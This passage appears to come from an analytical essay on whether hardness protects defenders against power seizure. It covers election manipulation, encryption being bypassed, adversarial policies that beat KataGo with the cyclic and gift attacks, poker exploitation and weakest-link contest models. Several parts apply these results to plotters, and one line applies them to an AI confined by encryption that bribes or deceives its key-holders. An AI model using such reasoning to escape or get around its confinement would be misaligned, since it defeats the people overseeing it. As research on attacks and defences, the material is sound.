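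Conitzer and Sandholm's proof is less reassuring than it sounds. The manipulator in it has a vote of weight zero, so the only difficulty is deciding whether a candidate has any chance of winning, however small. A real manipulator doesn't need to distinguish a chance of zero from one in a trillion. If they can simulate the other voters, they can estimate a candidate's chance well by random sampling. Measuring the small effect of a single ballot takes more simulations, but that is more a matter of waiting longer than of computational complexity.

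A manipulator's lack of information can protect an election even when computing power isn't the obstacle. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks received only summaries of the votes, such as which candidate would win each one-on-one contest. With six candidates there are only 720 possible ballots, so a manipulator who saw every vote could test them all.

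The networks learned to exploit the Borda count even with limited information. They did much worse against instant runoff, the single-winner form of STV, although a manipulator with full information can gain quite a lot by exploiting it. When the simulation placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating three of the eight rules. One of the three was Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate when there are many candidates. But the networks did learn to exploit Nanson's rule in two other simulations, so its hardness can't explain why it resisted them in this one.

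Holliday and colleagues also trained networks to accept any profitable ballot instead of looking for the best one, and this made no noticeable difference.

### Why encryption does better

Bartholdi and colleagues compared their aim to that of cryptography, where encoding and authorized decoding should be easy and unauthorized decoding hard. They admitted they would have preferred a rule that is dependably hard to abuse, not just hard in the worst case. Encryption comes much closer to this because the defender creates the problem the attacker has to solve.

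A program that encrypts a file typically starts by drawing a secret key at random, often 128 binary digits long. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such keys, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all, and no much faster method is known for breaking a good cipher, even if the attacker knows everything about the program except the key. Adding one digit to the key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the owner.

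Nobody designs an election this way. The voters' opinions determine the problem a manipulator faces, and the experiments suggest that opinions rarely produce a hard one. An encryption key also lets its owner decode a message in a fraction of a second, while everyone else has to search. A voting rule gives honest participants no such secret to make their task easier than the manipulator's.

*Public-key encryption* lets people who have never met send each other secret messages. In the RSA system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, the recipient randomly chooses two prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but the only known practical ways to decode it require the two primes or something equivalent. The published number must be chosen this way because a whole number drawn at random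 is often easy to start factoring (half are even), while a product of two large primes has no small factors.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's rival system, also from 1978, shows why NP-hardness alone isn't enough. It was based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is NP-hard in general, but easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. In the list 2, 3, 7, 15, 31, for example, a total of 24 must include 15, then 7, then 2. The recipient kept an easy list secret and published a disguised version that looked like a hard one. In 1982 Shamir found an efficient way to undo the disguise, which made the system's cases easy to solve even though the general problem is still NP-hard.

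No one has proved that factoring or breaking a standard cipher is hard. People trust encryption because many experts have tried to break it and failed. The AI-generated refutations of the exponential time hypothesis weakened that kind of evidence, but they don't threaten encryption directly. A logical formula for a 128-bit cipher has thousands of variables, and at that size the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is also in the thousands, so trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys would be far quicker.

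A better attack on factoring itself would be much more serious. Engineers expect large quantum computers to make one possible, and have begun to replace RSA with systems based on other problems. Replacing RSA protects new messages, but an attacker who has stored old ones can still decode them once RSA is broken.

### Getting in without breaking the code

Most attackers get around encryption without waiting for a mathematical discovery. Shamir, who helped invent one major encryption system and broke another, said in a Turing Award lecture that cryptography is typically "bypassed, not penetrated".

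The security engineer Ross Anderson had documented this in 1993 in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a survey of fraud against bank cash machines. Anderson found that most of the frauds came from mistakes in how banks built and managed the systems, although the designers had prepared for skilled attackers who would try to break the codes. A stronger cipher would not have stopped the bank employees who issued extra cards for customers' accounts, or the thieves who watched people type their PINs and then picked up discarded receipts that showed the full account number.

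Encryption protects information only while it is encrypted. Somebody has to read the message at each end, and a person or machine has to hold the key. An attacker can bribe or deceive these people, take over the computer that displays the message, or exploit a key that the program didn't choose truly at random. An AI confined by encryption, as Adams proposes, could try the same things.

In elections too, someone who can't work out how to vote strategically may be able to pay other people to change their votes, or add a candidate who splits an opponent's support. Faliszewski and colleagues mention organizers who hold a vote on an inconvenient date or in a place that some voters can't easily reach. They proved that under Copeland's rule it is NP-hard to determine whether such changes to the voters or candidates, or a limited number of bribes, can make a chosen candidate win. But these are again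 worst-case results about exact limits, and an organizer who can exclude a thousand opposing voters doesn't need to work out that excluding 612 would be enough.

### When hardness protects a defender

Hardness is a reliable defence when almost every case the attacker might meet is hard. Merkle and Hellman's system and the voting rules both failed this test, although each rested on an NP-hard problem. In practice, somebody has to design the hardness in, usually by drawing a long random secret. A government can do this for its launch codes or for the digital signatures on its military orders, but it can't choose its generals' loyalties or its citizens' opinions at random to make the plotters' problem hard.

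The attacker must also have no easier way to reach the same goal. If breaking a key would take 10<sup>19</sup> years but a clerk who can use it would accept a bribe of $50,000, the system offers about $50,000 worth of protection, and doubling the length of the key adds nothing. Signed orders stop a plotter from forging a command from the president, but the plotter can still win over the officer who signs, and soldiers can still obey a commander who has no signature.

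Defenders can make some of these workarounds harder. In 1979 Shamir published a way to split a key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can use it together but any two learn nothing about it. This doesn't depend on a hard problem, so no amount of computing power helps an attacker who has only two shares. The attacker has to corrupt a third holder, and anyone approached might report the attempt. However, splitting the key also creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can't use the key can still disable it by removing three of the five holders.

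## Experiments on beating superhuman game programs

A program that plays Go has no secret like an encryption key to protect it and relies on playing better than its opponents. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether that is enough by training weak programs to beat strong ones.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can compute perfect play, and every Go program almost certainly has flaws. Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability either, because that requires finding the best possible response to it.

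Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed estimating a program's exploitability instead of computing it exactly. An attacking program plays against the target, uses search to look ahead, and learns from the results. Whatever it wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on the target's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. In small games where a computer can find the exact exploitability, the estimates converged to that figure. An attacker trained this way also learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that the attacker won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without looking ahead and 65% when it used 800 search steps a move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 steps plays at least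 as well as a top-200 professional.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. With 4,096 search steps a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Without search, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

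The attacking program, which they call an *adversary*, has nearly the same design as KataGo but learns differently:

1. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When it looks ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo's own training has no need for this, since both sides are the same program.
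3. It starts with a random network and plays an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

The adversary could run the copy's network on any position but could not see its weights. During games it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or about three weeks on one graphics chip, which is 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and so did the adversary. Under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches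 no enemy stones, so the scattered stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory.

Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so the attack exploits a quirk of the scoring rules more than a weakness at Go. Wang and colleagues easily fixed it by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Even without this rule, the adversary won only 15% of games when KataGo searched eight steps a move, unless the adversary used far more computing power to simulate KataGo's search exactly.

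### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This took 2,223 GPU-days, roughly 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the resulting attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, which the adversary then surrounds in turn. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

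This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps a move. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at the same level of search. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two programs play each color equally often, the value of the game is 0. The original KataGo's exploitability is then at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

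More search helped KataGo less than one might expect. With ten million search steps per move, which take over an hour even on expensive home computers, it still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at the low end KataGo loses more often than it wins.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues looked for a loop like this because it distinguishes an exploit from a program that is simply better. The cyclic attack is a clear exception to a pattern some researchers had proposed, that such loops become rare in real games as players get stronger because better players beat worse ones more consistently.

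Self-play seems to have missed the problem because large rings rarely come up between two good players. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, estimates that such positions appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games, too few for the network to learn a general method of judging them. In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. KataGo's training didn't reach one, even though it produced a program far beyond human ability.

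Finding this flaw was much harder than using it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practiced with it or used it to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring problem or the passing trick. The researchers' simple hand-written attacks also failed against the repaired version.

But once the adversary had found the attack, people could learn it from the records of its games. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied these records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search steps a move. Other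 people have since used the attack against several more programs.

The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against. It won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. A person who understood the idea could adjust it to a new opponent, while the adversary still played as if its opponent would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit on a public program and then use it against a private one. An attacker trying to seize power may therefore need only a copy of a system with the same flaw as the target, not a copy of the target itself.

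### Attempts to remove the flaw

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 search steps a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, which extended its training by about half. It won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 steps a move, still by capturing rings.

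In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses more thoroughly. They expected Go to favor the defender because the programs are far better than humans, an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and people can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid losing a ring.

The first defence was the one KataGo's developers had adopted, which by then included more positions and had run for more than twice as long. It cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but retraining the adversary brought the rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Another adversary found a new trick, called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from capturing one back. This adversary won 91% of its games against a December 2023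 network at 512 search steps, after training with 6% as much computing power as that network. KataGo's network receives direct input showing which moves the repetition rule forbids, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the mistake.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary. They started with the KataGo network that had lost to the cyclic attack and trained it further, with 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the improved version, and repeated the process for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, given 256 search steps a move. But the last adversary beat the last version of KataGo in 90% of games, using 26% as much computing power, and still won 42% when KataGo used 65,536 search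 steps a move.

All of the adversaries in this arms race attacked rings, which differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. Humans find these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network didn't generalize from one to the next.

The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo and the other programs that people had beaten with the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which analyze the board by combining information from small areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a *transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 search steps a move, it played at about the level of the best humans and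 won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a more likely cause of the weakness than convolutional networks.

The table lists the adversaries' win rates from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the nonprofit FAR.AI.

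| Version attacked | Type of attack | Adversary's win rate, with the program's search steps a move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | Retrained cyclic | 56% at 65,536 |
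| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Last adversary of the series | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | New adversary, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 |

The defences gave some protection. The new adversary in the second-to-last row was not trained in the earlier rounds of the arms race, so it is the fairest test of whether the defensive training would stop an outsider. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the version it attacked. It did well when that version used 512 search steps per move, but stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 steps. By contrast, the original adversary had gone quickly from beating the undefended KataGo at low search to beating it at high search. A defender that can search eight times as much per move can therefore get a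 lot of protection against this attacker. The protection wasn't dependable, since the last adversary of the series still won often at much higher search.

Defending against a known attack also took little computing power. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them, so most of the computing power needed for a good defence went into finding attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computing power. Neither team showed that its approach works.

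### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has become stronger since those tests. According to its training page, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games since November 2020, and its strongest rated network dates from April 2026. In August 2026, its developers released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

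These improvements are in ordinary play, where KataGo was already far ahead of humans when the adversaries beat it. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply to current networks. Their transformer experiment suggests that changing the architecture won't remove the flaw by itself, but KataGo's new networks may also have learned from far more ring positions than that program did.

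A match in July 2026 shows how hard it is for a human to beat KataGo by playing well. People can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, so Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game but won the other two (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026).

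In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. This is a sound way to protect a lead and doesn't depend on a particular flaw in KataGo. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win by good play, while Pelrine, who knew how to exploit an older version, could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

### Games with an equilibrium within reach

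Go programs improve by beating copies of themselves, and nobody can check how close they are to an equilibrium. In small poker-like games, researchers can use methods designed to approach an equilibrium and can often measure how far the resulting strategy is from one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that one such method, used by DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, might find and remove weaknesses like the ring problem.

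*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) adapted DeepNash's method to Liar's Poker. Each player holds a hidden hand of digits, and the players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone challenges, the bidder can bid once more or have the digits counted. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid is right and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong. The program, Solly, played a version with three digits per hand against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. It won 48% of its hands against single opponents and 54% against two at a time. Each figure comes from 100 hands, too few to show a difference in skill.

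Dewey and colleagues also trained attackers against frozen versions of Solly, and found that training made Solly harder to exploit. In the three-player game, an attacker facing two copies of a barely trained Solly won about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2 for winning every round with a successful bid. Against well-trained versions, this fell to about 0.25. In the two-player game, the attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly, an average gain of 0.12 units a hand. The adversary trained against KataGo averaged about 0.95 on the same scale, even though KataGo played at a superhuman level.

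This comparison makes Solly look harder to exploit than the evidence supports. Its attackers were small networks trained for a million steps, and their winnings are only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. Larger networks did no better, but a longer search might find a stronger attack. Early in its training, the cyclic adversary also failed against the strongest KataGo network, so researchers who had stopped training it then would have considered KataGo much safer than it was.

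In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to win more from weak opponents than an equilibrium strategy would. The program uses the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent to adjust its play. Its training opponents included strong versions of itself, older versions with various weaknesses, and simple programs that imitate typical human faults such as betting too aggressively.

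In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, AlphaExploitem won about 1 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand against flawed opponents. A program trained only against strong versions of itself won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. AlphaExploitem also did better in Leduc against flawed opponents not seen in training, and its results stayed close to equilibrium against opponents that played an equilibrium strategy. When Murgoci and colleagues withheld the record of earlier hands, its winnings fell by about half, so much of the gain came from adapting to the particular opponent. But the flawed opponents never changed their strategies in response, which is the easiest case for an exploiter.

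An opponent who pretends to have a weakness could turn this kind of learning against the exploiter. Li and Huang address the danger by setting a limit on how exploitable their program may become. It works as follows:

1. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations and calculates a range for the true frequency. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 30% of the time, while this opponent has raised 60% of the time in 400 such situations. The range might run from 48% to 72%.
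2. If the whole range is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency, the program treats the difference as real. It assumes the smallest deviation that fits, in this case a raising frequency of 48%.
3. It computes several responses that hedge to different degrees between exploiting this model and playing an equilibrium.
4. For each response that it considers using, it computes how much a perfect opponent could win from it. It adopts the response only if the answer is within a budget, such as 0.15 chips a hand.

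The last step doesn't use the model of the opponent. If the model is wrong, the program may miss a profit, but its average result can't fall more than 0.15 chips a hand below the value of the game, even against an opponent who knows its strategy. In Leduc hold'em, the method gained 6.2 times as much as the cautious rule, which requires firm proof of profit. A program that used the same model but alternated between an equilibrium strategy and the full best response had an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand, nearly 14 times the budget. Another version, which played the best response as soon as it had a model, lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of the opponents it was trying to exploit.

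This is good evidence that a player can exploit an opponent without becoming easy to exploit, provided it can solve the game first. The safety check searches the complete game tree, which is feasible in Leduc but impossible in Go. Even in a somewhat larger version of Leduc, the program often ran out of hands before it had enough evidence to act. Someone planning to seize power can't calculate a plan's worst possible outcome, so they can't limit their risk in this way.

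### Practice without consequences

The Go experiments gave the adversary advantages that someone plotting to seize power would rarely have. It could play as many games as it needed against an exact copy of the target. KataGo's developers had also published every earlier version, so the adversary could train against weak versions before facing stronger ones. If it had started as a random network against the strongest version, it would have lost almost every game and learned little.

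KataGo also never changed during a match. A person who lost a large ring in one game would look out for rings in the next, but the frozen program lost 1,048 games in a row. In the arms race, KataGo adapted only between rounds, so each new adversary could train against a fixed version. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that would update while the attacker is still learning, but they didn't test any. KataGo needed little training to learn to beat a fixed attack, which suggests that a defender that kept adapting could do considerably better.

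The rules were fixed and known to both sides, which limited each side but also protected it from the other. KataGo couldn't refuse to play or add a rule against rings, while a government can cut off communications or arrest a suspect. The adversary couldn't bribe KataGo's operator or unplug the computer, though plotters do use methods like these.

The adversary also faced no penalty for losing. With its 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero, an attacker who could keep trying would have about a 96% chance of winning at least once in 50 independent games. An attacker who got only one game, and would go to prison for losing it, would have a 94% chance of that outcome. Pelrine's win rate of over 90% against a bot that the researchers didn't run is more relevant to a single attempt, but Pelrine could rely on an exploit that a program had already found and tested in a very large number of games with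 no penalty for losing.

Winning this way also doesn't make the adversary a strong player. Its moves work only because KataGo answers them badly. Against an amateur who rescues the ring, the same moves waste stones. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 search steps a move, and searching further didn't help and may have lowered its win rate. A stronger player usually benefits from thinking longer, but the adversary's success came from one mistaken evaluation by KataGo's network.

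A political exploit may be just as narrow. A forged order that deceives one garrison fails against a commander who telephones to confirm it. The exploit is much more useful if many defenders share the flaw, as the Go programs did. Different teams built those programs but trained them in similar ways, and once a person understood the trick, it worked on nearly all of them. Armies that follow the same procedures could also share a flaw, as could agencies that depend on similarly trained AI systems. If the defenders don't share one, an attacker who takes one ministry by a trick has to find another way to deal with the rest of the government. The adversary never faced that problem, because KataGo couldn't recover from the loss of a large ring before the game ended.

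## Contests in which one lost target decides the outcome

KataGo lost whole games when a single large ring of its stones was captured. In other contests, a defender can lose something important and carry on. The number of flaws an attacker needs therefore depends on how the parts of the defence rely on one another.

### Single points of failure, attack chains and backups

Suppose a defender has 100 targets and loses everything if any one of them falls. If each target independently has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. An attacker who tries every target therefore has about a 63% chance of winning, even though each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. To survive 95% of the time, the defender would need each target to have about a 99.95% chance of holding. But if the first failed attempt leads to the attacker's arrest, the attacker's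 chance of winning is only 1%.

An attacker who has to complete a long chain of steps is in the opposite position. If each step has a 90% chance of working, the 20-step plot described earlier succeeds only about 12% of the time. But if the attacker can retry any failed step once without being noticed, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plot succeeds 82% of the time.

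Backups make a defence more reliable than any one of its parts. If any two of three safeguards are enough and each holds independently with probability 0.9, the defence survives with probability 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1, or about 0.97.

These figures assume that failures are independent. Real failures often share a cause, such as a fault in software that every safeguard uses, or an informer who knows every step of a plot. The table shows what happens if each part is as reliable as before, but some or all of its failures come from a cause that affects every part at once.

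| Structure | Independent failures | Half of each part's failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence survives if all 100 targets hold (0.99 each) | 37% | 60% | 99% |
| Attack succeeds if all 20 steps work (0.9 each) | 12% | 32% | 90% |
| Defence survives if two of three safeguards hold (0.9 each) | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The middle column is based on an assumed 5% chance that something disables all three safeguards. When that doesn't happen, each safeguard holds about 94.7% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%.

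Failures with a common cause help the side that needs every step to succeed and hurt the side that relies on backups. A government gains little from having three security agencies if they all depend on the same AI system. If a plot has 20 independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it has about a 12% chance of succeeding overall. The chance is higher if every step depends on one skill, such as forging messages convincingly.

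The 99% in the first row is less comforting than it looks, because an attacker's effort affects how often the targets fail. If all 100 targets share a design, the attacker can concentrate on finding one flaw in it, and the defenders can concentrate on repairing that design.

### Weakest-link contests

Game theorists have studied what happens when both sides choose how much effort to put into each target. Many of their models descend from the *Colonel Blotto game*, which the mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921, according to Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players divide limited resources among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In the standard game, a player's score is the total value of the contests it wins, so a player can lose one contest out of 20 and still come out ahead.

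In a *weakest-link* contest, the defender has to hold every target and the attacker needs to take only one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the term in 1983 for a ring of dikes around an island, which floods if any section fails. The defender gets a prize worth *v<sub>D</sub>* if all *n* targets hold, and the attacker gets a prize worth *v<sub>A</sub>* if at least one falls. Neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses.

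The result depends on the rule that decides each target. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyzed a *lottery rule*, under which greater effort improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. If the attacker spends *x<sub>A</sub>* on a target and the defender spends *x<sub>D</sub>*, then

$$\Pr(\text{target holds}) = \frac{x_D}{x_A + x_D}$$

Under this rule an attacker should spread its effort. Suppose the defender has put 16 tokens on each of four targets and the attacker has 12 to spend. Putting all 12 on one target gives the attacker a 43% chance (12/28) of winning it. Putting three on each target gives only a 16% chance at each, but a 50% chance of winning at least one.

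In equilibrium the attacker therefore attacks every target equally. If *v<sub>D</sub>* is at least (*n* − 1)*v<sub>A</sub>*, the defender also covers every target equally, and the two sides' spending is in proportion to their prizes. This gives

$$\Pr(\text{all targets hold}) = \left(\frac{v_D}{v_A + v_D}\right)^n$$

When the defender's prize is 200 tokens and the attacker's is 40, a defender with four targets holds each one five times out of six, but holds all four only 48% of the time. It spends about 64 tokens to win 96 on average. With six targets its average profit is zero, and with more than six it sometimes gives up without spending anything. Clark and Konrad found that with enough targets the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each one.

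*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) analyzes an *auction rule*, under which whoever spends more on a target always wins it. Both sides have to randomize their spending, because an opponent who knew the exact amounts could narrowly outspend them on the targets that mattered. In one equilibrium, the defender draws a random amount and puts that same amount on every target. If an attacker puts 30 tokens on one target and 20 on another, it wins only if the defender's amount is below 30, so the 20 are wasted. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target, which it chooses at random.

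The defender's prospects depend on its relative strength:

$$\alpha = \frac{v_D}{n\,v_A}$$

If α is 1 or more, the defender keeps every target with probability 1 − 1/(2α). If α is below 1, the probability is α/2, because the defender sometimes leaves every target unprotected. With four targets, a prize of 200 for the defender and a prize of 40 for the attacker, α is 1.25 and the defence holds 60% of the time. Raising the attacker's prize to 80 lowers this to 31%.

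A defender can therefore do well despite having to hold every target. If its prize is 2,000 and the attacker's is 40, α is 12.5 and the defender holds all four targets 96% of the time. The attacker doesn't attack at all 92% of the time. Raising the attacker's cost per unit of force has the same effect as shrinking the attacker's prize, so if that cost is ten times as high, α is too.

Backups also improve the defender's position. Suppose the defender replaces each of the four targets with a pair, and the attacker has to take both members of a pair to win. In Kovenock and Roberson's formula, a pair counts as only half a target. With prizes of 200 and 80, the chance that the defence holds rises from 31% to 60%. The defender guards at most one member of each pair, chosen at random, and the attacker has to attack both because it doesn't know which.

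Kovenock and Roberson (2015) found a similar pattern for networks that an attacker wants to split apart. The attacker strikes one randomly chosen minimal set of points whose loss would disconnect the network. One flaw is enough only when the smallest such set contains a single point.

Other models give each side a fixed average budget instead of letting it decide how much to spend. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, restate the known result that, in the basic version, each side's chance of winning depends on the number of targets times the attacker's budget, divided by the defender's budget. If this ratio is 1, each side has an even chance. A defender with 100 targets therefore needs 100 times the attacker's budget to win half the time, and 1,000 times to win 95%.

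These models leave out several things that help real defenders. In the models, each unit of effort protects only one target, while a real police investigation or a warning to all staff can protect many at once. A failed attacker loses only what it spent, whereas a real one may go to prison. Both sides choose their efforts at the same time, so the defender can't respond once an attack has begun. On the other hand, the defender in these models knows exactly how many targets it has, which a real government or company may not.

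### How people attacked and defended

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both rules on 96 students at Purdue University. Each student played 40 rounds under one of the two rules, half as attacker and half as defender, with a new random opponent every round. There were four targets. The defender's prize was always 200 tokens, while the attacker's was 40 in half of the rounds and 80 in the rest. Players lost all the tokens they put on the targets, and the researchers paid them for four randomly chosen rounds at 26 tokens to the dollar, plus a $20 fee.

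The table gives the equilibrium prediction first and then the actual result.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker won | Attacker struck at most one target | Defender covered all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% / 51% | 0% / 54% | 100% / 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% / 68% | 0% / 51% | 83% / 84% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% / 33% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% / 68% | 100% / 81% | 63% / 62% |

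Defenders mostly behaved as the theory predicts, and many who faced the stronger attacker defended no targets at all. Under the auction rule with a prize of 80, they left all four targets undefended in 30% of rounds, compared with a predicted 37.5%.

Attackers concentrated on a single target under both rules, although this is a mistake under the lottery rule. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that the students used a rule of thumb, putting everything into one attack because one success is enough. If so, the close match with equilibrium under the auction rule may have been partly luck.

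The rule of thumb seems to have cost attackers little. Kovenock and colleagues matched the attackers' choices against randomly drawn defenders from the same rounds. When they excluded attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount, strikes on a single target earned an average of 3.8 tokens with a prize of 40, while strikes on all four earned 6.7. With a prize of 80, the averages were 23.4 and 29.5. The difference almost disappeared when they included the heavy spenders.

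This is good evidence that an attacker can do fairly well in such a contest without solving it. The students came within seven percentage points of the predicted win rate in every version. But both sides tended to spend more than the theory predicts, and attackers with a prize of 40 under the auction rule lost 4.5 tokens a round on average, when they could have broken even by doing nothing. An overconfident plotter might likewise attack when the odds don't justify it, so defenders can't count on poor odds to deter an attack.

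The students knew that there were exactly four targets, that all four were alike, and that any one of them would win the prize. They only had to decide how much to spend and where, without having to search for a flaw.

### Searching for one good option

The advantage of needing only one flaw is smaller if flaws are hard to find, and a more intelligent attacker may find them faster. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, has a simple model of how much faster. A searcher tests options one at a time, and a share *r* of the options is productive. With probability β, which represents skill, the searcher goes straight to a productive option. Otherwise it picks one at random. Each test therefore succeeds with a probability of

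$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

and the speed advantage of a better searcher, with skill β<sub>1</sub>, over a worse one, with skill β<sub>2</sub>, is the ratio of their success rates:

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_1)}{\pi(\beta_2)}$$

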